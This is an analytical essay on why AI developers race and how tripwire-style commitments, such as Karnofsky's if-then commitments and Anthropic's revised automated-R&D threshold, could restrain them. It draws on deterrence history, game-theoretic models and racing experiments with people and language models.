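*The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) tested Schelling's account of tripwire forces by comparing cases in which the defending country had stationed different numbers of troops. In March 1949, up to 20,000 American troops were in South Korea, whose own army had about 60,000. When the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion, Stalin asked how many Americans were there, then turned him down. By September the North Koreans estimated that only 500 to 2,400 remained. Stalin approved an invasion in April 1950, on the understanding that it would be over quickly, and North Korea attacked on 25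 June.

The small force failed to deter the attack, even though the United States then sent an army to defend South Korea. Reiter and Poast attribute this to the lure of a *fait accompli*, in which an attacker hopes to seize territory before help arrives and then be too hard to remove. A larger force can slow the invasion, but a tripwire can only trigger a response, which may come too late. In their view, deterrence therefore depends on a defender's ability to stop an attack as well as its willingness to fight.

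Between Stalin's refusal and his approval, the Soviet Union also tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists won power in China. Reiter and Poast don't claim that the American withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion. Schelling had suggested that the communist side misjudged what America would do, perhaps because the message was unclear. In a January 1950 speech, Secretary of State Dean Acheson had described an American defence perimeter that appeared to leave out South Korea. But documents released since then show that Soviet and Chinese officials dismissed the speech as a smokescreen, and Stalin kept worrying about American intervention.

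Reiter and Poast's third case is the German invasion of Belgium in 1914. Germany planned to defeat France by crossing Belgium quickly, and Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the plan, wrote that this would be very difficult if the British army was already there. Reiter and Poast conclude that a large British force would have prevented the invasion and that a small one probably would not have. Britain had stationed no troops in Belgium, so both conclusions are informed guesses.

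Even the success in Berlin is doubtful. East German and Soviet records from the main Berlin crises contain no plan to invade West Berlin, which suggests there was no invasion to deter. In the summer of 1961, the communist governments were debating whether they could deter NATO. This is strong evidence against Schelling's belief that the garrison was holding back the Soviet army, but it is not conclusive, because the garrison may have made an invasion so unthinkable that officials never discussed one.

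### Do dead soldiers force a government's hand?

A tripwire force also depends on how the public reacts when its soldiers are killed, or at least on how the attacker expects the public to react. Reiter and Poast list several cases in which Americans were killed and the United States did not go to war in response. By the end of October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers had killed 126 people, but President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. After the deaths of American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew its troops.

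Survey experiments have given mixed results. The political scientist Michael Tomz asked people to imagine that one country had invaded another and that the American president had threatened to drive the invaders out but hadn't done it. People disapproved of the president more if they read that 20 Americans had died in the early fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns obtained a similar result in Britain. In their story, terrorists captured soldiers and the prime minister broke a promise to act, and some versions mentioned that four pilots had died.

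Both experiments measured disapproval of a leader who had failed to carry out a threat, but people may disapprove of that without wanting a war. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward addressed Schelling's question more directly with a series of surveys about troops stationed abroad in various conflicts. According to Reiter and Poast, the tripwire effect in these surveys was small, limited to certain situations or absent.

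Some scholars still defend the tripwire. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism makes a government honour its commitment to an ally once it has stationed even a small force on the ally's territory. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017), which uses data since the Second World War, found that deterrence was stronger when more of America's military strength was on an ally's territory, and failed more often when more of it was nearby but outside that territory. This fits Schelling's argument, since nearby forces can more easily stay out of a war. But forces on the ground may also help to defeat an invasion, so the result doesn't show that a token force would be enough.

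### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

Leaders might also bind themselves with words. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon gave the name *audience costs* to the political damage that leaders suffer when they don't follow through on a threat. He argued that democratic leaders suffer more of it, which gives other countries more reason to believe their threats.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard challenged this in *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011). They looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoided threats clear enough to trap them, and voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said. Voters who did care about national honour could be angry about a retreat even without a prior threat. Snyder and Borghard also argued that authoritarian opponents didn't understand democratic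 threats the way the theory requires.

This is consistent with the experiments, because Tomz asked what people would think of a president who had made a plain threat and abandoned it, while Snyder and Borghard found that presidents seldom put themselves in that position. Some surveys cited by Reiter and Poast also show that a president can avoid much of the disapproval by explaining the retreat well afterward.

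### How often did states give up their options?

According to Reiter, states have almost never managed to bind themselves, at least when the commitment is to go to war. He writes that all the alliances formed since 1945 contain language that lets their members stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. The North Atlantic Treaty, for instance, lets each member decide how much help to give. Reiter finds no clear violation of any of these alliances, but this is weak evidence that they are binding, because the treaties allow members to stay out.

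Reiter also finds that no state has tried to make its threats more credible by letting a computer start a war. He concludes that the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", did not give computers that power, although many people describe it as a real doomsday machine.

Reiter (2025), in *Tripwire Force Deployments*, argues that Presidents Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small forces to Europe to serve as tripwires. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American leaders saw that troop deaths might drag them into a war and took steps to make such deaths less likely. Schelling, by contrast, reports that when the government asked Congress for permission to station army divisions in Europe, it said openly that their purpose was to guarantee American involvement. Officials may not have told Congress their real motive, and whole divisions are more than a token force.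 But the public statement does show that they wanted the Soviets to think America could not stay out of a war in Europe.

Reiter is less convincing on how dangerous past crises were. *Untied Hands* (Reiter, 2025), a short summary of the book, argues that crises rarely run out of control because governments don't want them to. It cites the recent fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States, in which Iran attacked an American base that it knew had missile defences. Such restraint is evidence for his view, but the absence of a nuclear war doesn't show that the risk was small. As Schelling observed, someone who survives one round of Russian roulette shouldn't conclude that the game is safe.

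Reiter accepts that states sometimes bind themselves, but only in narrow circumstances and no more tightly than they think they must. In 1964, for example, President Lyndon Johnson believed an alliance obliged America to defend South Vietnam. The Norwegian and Swiss orders came close to putting the decision to fight beyond their governments' control, but they concerned the defence of each country's own territory, which an attacker would have expected anyway.

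States usually prefer to *sink costs*, which means paying in advance to show that they care, rather than close off their options. A government that pays to move an army to a border probably takes the dispute seriously, but it can still bring the army home.

Reiter thinks leaders avoid some binding devices because the devices would work, and might draw a country into a war it would rather have stayed out of, so this avoidance doesn't show that binding devices fail. He doesn't extend his finding to constitutions or sentencing rules, and he expects people to bind themselves more readily when a mistake would do less harm. An AI developer whose tripwire halts a release by mistake loses money and time, which is far less than a state could lose in a nuclear war. Its managers may still refuse to bind themselves if they think a delay of a few months could make them lose the race.

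## When do rivals hold back without any binding device?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every other developer would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with this exchange and ask why coordination should be so hard.

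An agreement needs enforcing only if someone would gain by breaking it. In the payoff tables for Chicken and related games, each developer chose once, so neither could respond to the other's choice. Real developers can watch each other and change speed. Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each plans to hold back until the other races, then race in every later round. A developer that races first gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later one. It does at least as well by continuing to hold back if it values a point in the next round at least half as much as a point now.

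Two developers may each plan to hold back as long as the other does, and to race from then on if the other races. Game theorists call this plan a *grim trigger*. Neither developer has bound itself to anything, but each believes the other's threat because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. A commitment device is worth using only where this sort of restraint would fail.

### Keeping pace with safety

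Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when self-interest would restrain two AI developers. At every moment, each developer chooses a speed between zero and full speed. A year at full speed adds one unit to its capability. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed rate g of less than one unit a year. There is no risk of disaster while both developers stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as that developer moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits, whichever of them was ahead. Until then, a developer's profits rise with its own capability, at rate α, and fall with its rival's, at a smaller rate β.

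In this model, developers pace by reaching the threshold and then moving exactly as fast as it does. Suppose the threshold moves at half the racing speed (g = 0.5), and that at racing speed a developer's own progress raises its profits by 30% a year (α = 0.3) while its rival's progress lowers them by 10% (β = 0.1). If both race, each one's profits grow by 20% a year. If both pace, profits grow by 10% without any danger, so racing adds 10 percentage points of growth. In the simplest version of the model, the *hazard*, which is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, is the same however far the leader is above the threshold. Pacing together is then at least as good as racing together when the hazard is at least 10%, or in general at least (1 − g)(α − β).

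That figure compares the results when both developers make the same choice. Each developer's decision also depends on what it could gain by racing while its rival kept pacing. Its profits would then grow by 25% a year, because a rival moving at half speed reduces its growth by only 5 percentage points. The table subtracts the hazard from the growth rate in each case.

| Yearly hazard | Race while the rival keeps pacing | Both pace | Both race |
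|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 12% | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| 18% | 7 | 10 | 2 |

At a hazard of 5%, the threat of future racing is useless, because both developers would rather race together than pace together. At 12%, a developer gains by breaking away if its rival doesn't respond, but loses if the rival races too, so the threat can keep both of them pacing. At 18%, no threat is needed, because the danger is high enough that a developer loses by breaking away even if its rival never responds.

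The cutoff between the last two cases is a hazard of (1 − g)α, or 15% with these numbers. Above it, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. A developer with a lead can keep the frontier safe by waiting on the threshold while its rival catches up. If the rival never slows down, the leader loses 15 points of growth a year by waiting, since it gives up half of its own 30% and gets nothing back from the rival. It therefore prefers waiting to racing only when the hazard is above 15%. When the hazard grows with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant hazard that would make racing equally unattractive, and the same two cutoffs apply.

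Between 10% and 15%, pacing and racing are both equilibria. The developers prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, a developer with a small lead waits for its rival, which never slows down, and then starts racing again. It ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. These developers lack a reason to expect pacing from each other, and a public agreement might supply one even without penalties.

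Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because developers can then grow faster without risk. If the threshold rose at 0.8 units a year instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs would fall to 4% and 6%. Patience also helps if the danger grows with the gap, since a patient developer gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years of a race. But restraint fails if the developers start too far above the threshold. Waiting for safety research to catch up would then mean years of lost growth while the danger continued, so both do better to keep racing.

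The model also assumes that everyone knows where the threshold is and how high the hazard is, and it counts only lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Developers that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

### When a rival finds out late

The threat of future racing deters a breach only if the rival notices the breach in time. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that there is a fixed delay before a model becomes visible to the rival and starts to earn money and create danger. With the numbers above, a developer that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When its rival finds out, both race at the same top speed, so the rival never closes the gap.

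The further the hazard is above the lower cutoff, the longer the delay pacing can survive. If developers discount future profits at 25% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about 8 months at a hazard of 10.5%, 17 months at 11% and a little over three years at 12%. Above 15%, pacing survives any delay. The inputs are invented, but the results suggest that a few months of secrecy matter mainly when pacing is only slightly better than racing. With any delay, however, both developers racing is also an equilibrium, no matter how high the hazard is, because a developer level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

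A developer may therefore gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator. This is a much weaker commitment than a promise to hold back, because the developer can still race whenever it likes, although its rival will see it do so.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which each developer advances at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger comes from building more advanced technology, not from using what already exists. If each developer immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, the race ends by a definite point, because a developer that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If developers learn of a stop too slowly, racing forever can become an equilibrium, in which case disaster is certain.

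Each developer may also suspect that the other is the kind that never stops. When that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the developers may stop immediately or race forever. A small increase in detection speed can then make matters worse, even though a large enough one helps. Each developer would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting for confirmation. But if both wait, neither stops. A developer is willing to stop first only when detection is fast enough that it loses little by doing so.

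### A race with a finish line

In both of these models, the developer that falls behind keeps earning money, whereas the loser of Tan's winner-takes-all race has little future income to protect by holding back. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models a race to be first, but lets developers choose how careful to be. Each developer divides scarce resources between moving faster, which improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and making the result safe.

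Splitting the same resources among more developers makes the race faster and more dangerous. Suppose, as a simplification, that a developer's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. With two equal developers, one that goes 10% faster raises its chance from 50% to about 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. With five, it raises its chance from 20% to about 21.6%, a relative gain of about 8%. The extra speed reduces safety by the same amount in both cases, so developers have more reason to speed up in the more crowded race.

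When the number of developers exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches artificial general intelligence. In a 2026 account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. Giving each developer more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner. In a crowded race, it also makes the result more dangerous, but with few developers it can make the result safer because they spend enough of the extra money on safety.

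Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a developer can sometimes gain by credibly committing itself to move slowly. The commitment lowers its chance of winning, but its rivals, with a slower competitor to beat, also slow down at least somewhat and spend more on safety. If one of them wins, the result is then less likely to ruin everyone. The developer gains when it values this reduction in danger more than the chance of winning it gave up. In Chicken, by contrast, a rival takes advantage of a developer that binds itself to hold back.

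How far rivals follow a laboratory that slows down is disputed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during the period between AI that automates software engineering for machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so a single pledge achieves much less than a common rule. How the rivals respond depends on how the winnings are divided.

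The 18 months and the 75% are starting assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research, and calculates how strongly they must want to win to do so. Because the model assumes this speed, it can't predict how fast real laboratories would race, but it is more useful for explaining why they would. Impatience and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates explain less than a tenth of the pressure to race at that speed, so the contest to come first has to explain the rest.

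If this is right, removing the contest would slow everyone down without binding anyone. Gan finds that this would happen if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger of its own research, so all three would choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Companies that published everything would also give up the lead their investors have paid for, so they might need a commitment device to make them do it.

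A developer may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make firms wait too long for this reason, though it can also make them release AI too early to gain the advantages of being first. Waiting to learn from a rival requires no promise, but it depends on another firm taking the risk.

### People racing for two pounds

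All these models assume that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other player. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them one and a half. If both chose the safe move, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose the unsafe move, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

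Unsafe moves also raised the risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After the first round, players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people did not play more safely at 90% than at 60%. A player's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe play either. The difference between the 10% group and the others is also uncertain. The researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 34% of the other players. The difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

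The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always play safe get 59 units each. If both always play unsafe, each can expect about 27 units when the maximum risk is 60% and about 7 when it is 90%. But a single unsafe move beats a player who always plays safe. Even in the 90% group, one unsafe move in nine rounds carries only a 10% risk and earns about 99 units on average. Players therefore had a strong reason to take a small risk, and to worry that the other player would do the same.

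The odds that a player would make an unsafe move were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to the unsafe move, but this result only just reached statistical significance. Among players who had just played unsafe themselves, the estimate was that those further ahead, not behind, were more likely to do it again. Both patterns came from exploring the data, not from testing a prediction made in advance.

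This experiment can show that rivalry is enough to make ordinary people take risks when a rival does, even when both would earn more by playing safe, but it can't show how often companies would do so. The players were strangers who couldn't talk, make contracts or build a reputation, and they had no shareholders or regulators. More importantly, a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, and the loser kept their earnings. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers hold back largely because one developer's disaster would ruin both, and the experiment doesn't test that motive.

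### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its moves followed a different pattern. The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of a person's next move, but a very weak predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's.

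The effect of falling behind was also inconsistent. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it played unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Pham and colleagues point out that unsafe moves are faster, so players who make many of them tend to end up in front. This could produce the reversal even if being ahead didn't make players take more risks. The same problem affects comparisons between leaders and laggards in the human experiment.

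A model can also produce a sensible-looking series of moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues questioned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven, about the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

The description of the executive affected the models' play more than any other factor tested. Changing it from the most cautious of six versions to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference to how they played. Because the models' behavior depends so heavily on the wording of their instructions, it is a poor guide to what a company's managers would do under pressure from a rival.

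## How would a deployment tripwire work, and when would its owner switch it off?

Where the fear of future racing isn't enough to restrain developers, one of them can set a tripwire by choosing its response in advance and trying to make it automatic. But the tripwire, like the American troops in West Berlin, is likely to leave the final decision to a person. Whether somebody at the company switches it off will depend on what they would gain or lose by doing so.

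### Trigger, measurement, response and override

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of *if-then commitments*, described them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, it will put certain precautions in place and delay the model until they are ready. Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction.

The trigger in this example is a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

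Measuring this directly would mean giving the model to such people and counting how many succeeded, which nobody can do safely. Researchers could ask volunteers to carry out the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the model in a chat, see where the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quick tests. In 2024 most developers simply asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on such questions would probably make a poor adviser, but so might one that does well, so quick tests are better at ruling the danger out than at confirming it. Even a bad score can mislead, because the model might have done better with different prompts, further training or more tools. Karnofsky suggests allowing for this with a *buffer*, by responding when the tests show that the capability is near.

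Once the tripwire is crossed, the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably keeps even determined users from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it, and Karnofsky expects this would mean pausing development as the warning signs appeared.

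The paper offers much less on the override. Karnofsky hoped that boards, outside auditors and eventually regulators would hold companies to their commitments, and he did not expect voluntary commitments to stop them from "racing toward large commercial opportunities". He also proposed an *escape clause*, which would let a developer drop its commitment, and so override its tripwire without breaking its word, if someone who hasn't made such a commitment is close to building a more capable model.

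Karnofsky counts it as an advantage that people who disagree about the danger can accept the same if-then commitment. Those who think the dangerous capability is decades away expect to do little more than run the tests. But that also makes a developer's signature weak evidence that it would accept a halt.

### Halting oneself and answering a rival

A developer using Karnofsky's tripwire must hold back once its own model sets the tripwire off. A developer could also build a tripwire that a rival's deployment sets off, after which the developer would stop holding back and race.

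If a self-halting tripwire goes off by mistake, its owner loses some weeks of sales, whereas a false alarm in a rival-directed one may start a race that neither side wanted. A buffer makes sense for the self-halting kind, where it is better to respond too early than too late. In a rival-directed tripwire, a buffer would mean racing because the rival *might* be about to deploy.

A tripwire that halts deployment loses its owner money, so the owner will be tempted to switch it off. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week and the missing safeguards will take ten weeks to build. Releasing the model immediately is worth $1 billion, so a penalty of $500 million would not prevent it. The same penalty would easily enforce a two-week halt, which costs the owner only $200 million. An open-ended halt is the hardest to enforce, because nobody knows beforehand how much revenue the owner will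 lose.

Some commitments combine the two kinds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company would delay development and deployment if it had, or was about to have, a "highly capable" model and there was clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon. The delay would last until the company could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead, so a rival's progress could end it.

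### What the override has to cost

Suppose a developer announces, "I hold if you hold, and I race if you race," and sees its rival's move before making its own. In the Chicken table, each gets 3 if both hold and 0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

Without a device, the rival can ignore the announcement. If the rival races, the developer will hold, because holding then gets it 1 and racing gets it 0. If the rival holds, the developer will race and get 4. The rival therefore gets 4 by racing and 1 by holding, so it races.

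The *override cost* is what a tripwire's owner loses by switching it off after it has been triggered. To deter the owner, this loss has to exceed what they would gain by switching it off.

| Rival's move | Announced response | Gain from overriding in Chicken | Gain from overriding in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Hold | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Races | Race | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

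In Chicken, the promise to hold and the threat to race are each credible only if overriding them carries a penalty above 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing together has a payoff of 2, only the promise needs such a penalty.

The two costs in Chicken are equal only because of the numbers in the table. If racing together were worth −8, the developer would gain 9 by backing out of its threat but still only 1 by breaking its promise. An override cost of 2 would then secure the promise but not the threat.

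A developer in Chicken also has a reason to make its threat to race binding but not its promise to hold. The rival then expects the developer to race either way, so it holds and gets 1 instead of 0. The developer races and gets 4, rather than the 3 it would have got by keeping its promise. A rival offered such a bargain should check what binds the developer to its promise, since the developer already has a reason to make the threat convincing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the developer needs a binding promise, because without one the rival races and both get 2.

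### A device that works some of the time

A tripwire can deter a rival even if the response isn't certain. Suppose the promise is secure, but if the rival races, the developer races in response only with probability p. Racing then gives the rival 4 if the developer doesn't respond and 0 if it does, an average of 4(1 − p). Holding gives the rival 3, so holding is better for it when p is above one quarter.

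This is a low threshold. If the developer notices 60% of breaches and carries out its response to half of those, it responds to 30% of all breaches, which is enough to deter the rival from racing. If it notices only 40%, it responds to 20%, and the rival races.

The device must be more reliable if the promise can fail too. Suppose the device works with probability p whichever move the rival makes, and the developer does whatever suits it best when the device fails. The rival then gets 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average by holding and 4(1 − p) by racing, so holding is better for it only if p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise must also be more than 50% reliable, because the rival gets 1 + 2p on average by holding and 2 by racing.

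### False alarms

Suppose both developers have tripwires, and a false alarm can set them off when both are holding. One developer races because it wrongly believes the other has raced, the other responds, and both get 0. If f is the chance that this happens, each developer gets 3(1 − f) on average. Without commitments, each would get 2 on average in the mixed equilibrium, where both choose their moves at random. Paired tripwires are better than no commitments only if f is below one third.

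That limit applies to the total chance that either device gives a false alarm while the arrangement lasts. If the devices have equal and independent chances of a false alarm, each chance must be below about 18%. If the combined chance is 3% a month, the cumulative chance reaches 31% after a year and passes one third in the fourteenth month. A developer that is confident its rival will give way expects a payoff of 4 without tripwires, so it will not want them even if they never fail.

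A worse crash makes a rival easier to deter but also makes false alarms more harmful. If racing together is worth −8, a 1-in-12 chance of retaliation is enough to make racing no better for the rival than holding. But uncommitted developers are also more careful in that game and average 2.8 each, so paired tripwires are an improvement only if the chance of a false alarm is below about 1.8%. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a false alarm leaves the developers racing, as they would have been without tripwires, so they gain as long as the tripwires sometimes work.

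False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a rival that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. With the payoffs in the Chicken table and a false-alarm chance of f, deterrence works only if the chance of retaliation after a real breach is more than 1/4 + 3f/4. If f is 20%, that threshold is 40%.

Letting the owner cancel some alarms can therefore help. Suppose a pair of tripwires catches 80% of real breaches and has a 20% chance of a false alarm. Each developer's average payoff is 2.4. If the owners can't tell which alarms are real and cancel half of them, the chance of a response to a real breach falls to 40% and the chance of a false alarm falls to 10%. This still deters the rival, because deterrence now requires only a 32.5% chance of a response, and each developer's average payoff rises to 2.7. If the owners cancel three quarters of the alarms, the chance of a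 response to a real breach falls to 20%, and the rival races. An owner that could recognize false alarms would do better still, but it would have to convince the rival that it cancelled only those.

### A threshold that Anthropic rewrote twice

These calculations assume that both sides can agree on whether the trigger has been met. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult that can be. The company wants to know when AI begins to dramatically speed up AI development, because dangerous capabilities of every kind might then arrive very quickly. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, and the word "doubled" has caused most of the difficulty.

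In February 2026, Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, as Anthropic acknowledged when it changed the wording in April. These differ because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so doubling their productivity needn't double the rate of progress.

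Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the April revision, defined doubling in terms of the pace of capabilities, so it now meant making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. If better algorithms and more computing would normally multiply a developer's effective resources by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would multiply them by 81. The baseline was the pace Anthropic would expect if AI were contributing little to research, which no one can observe because AI is already contributing.

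In July, Anthropic added a second comparison. Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest pace the company sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Suppose capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year and still do, but would now rise by only 5 without AI's help. This satisfies the April comparison, because progress is twice what it would have been without AI, but fails the July one, because progress is no faster than before.

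Anthropic also changed what must follow from the doubling. In April, it was enough that a continuation of the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", but in July, further acceleration had to seem likely. Both July changes made the threshold harder to meet. The company had a good reason for them, since it wanted to detect runaway progress, not AI that merely offsets a slowdown. In its record of changes, Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

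The July version took effect on the 8th. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had a week later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the company that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 but added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's and METR's uncertainty was much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned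 toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

In early November, people who had read many of the same documents came to different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) relies on METR's finding that progress in the year to October was about twice as fast as in the year before. The policy's baseline may be different, since it is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Three days later, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

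Zinner notes that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as what it observes. This is useful in a warning system, because the faster research has already happened by the time better test scores reveal it. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic had not said which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

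### Why a vague trigger is cheap to override

A vague trigger lets a developer continue by announcing that the trigger hasn't been met, whereas a clear one would force it to break its word in public. When the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments could likewise say that it hadn't triggered their commitments.

Suppose a tripwire's owner would gain 1 by overriding it, but would lose 3 in reputation if outsiders recognized what it had done. If everyone can see that the trigger has been met, the owner complies. If there is only a one-in-four chance that outsiders will agree that it has been met, the expected loss is 0.75, which is less than the gain, so the owner overrides the tripwire even though the penalty is unchanged.

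Managers who want to release a model can sincerely find the reassuring evidence more convincing, and colleagues will have trouble proving them wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. It dealt with this by writing reports on the risk of sabotage for all its more capable models, whether or not they had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a vague trigger when the response is a report, but it would be far more expensive if the response were a halt.

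A vaguely worded tripwire is also easier for a rival to avoid setting off. Suppose a developer has promised to hold back until its rival "deploys" a more powerful model. The rival might use the model internally, then share it with a few partners, then open a preview to a thousand customers, without ever taking a step large enough to justify the response.

Anthropic's behaviour in November is some evidence against the cynical view, because it announced that it had met the threshold when it could have defended the claim that it had not. However, meeting this threshold doesn't stop anything. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre in Oxford and London, explains that crossing it commits the company to pursue certain goals in its safety plan, including ambitious security research and keeping records of all critical work on AI development. Anthropic describes its goals as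 public targets, "not hard commitments". It therefore gave up fairly little by admitting that it had met the threshold. It would have given up much more under the earlier policy, described in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, in which a threshold could halt training.

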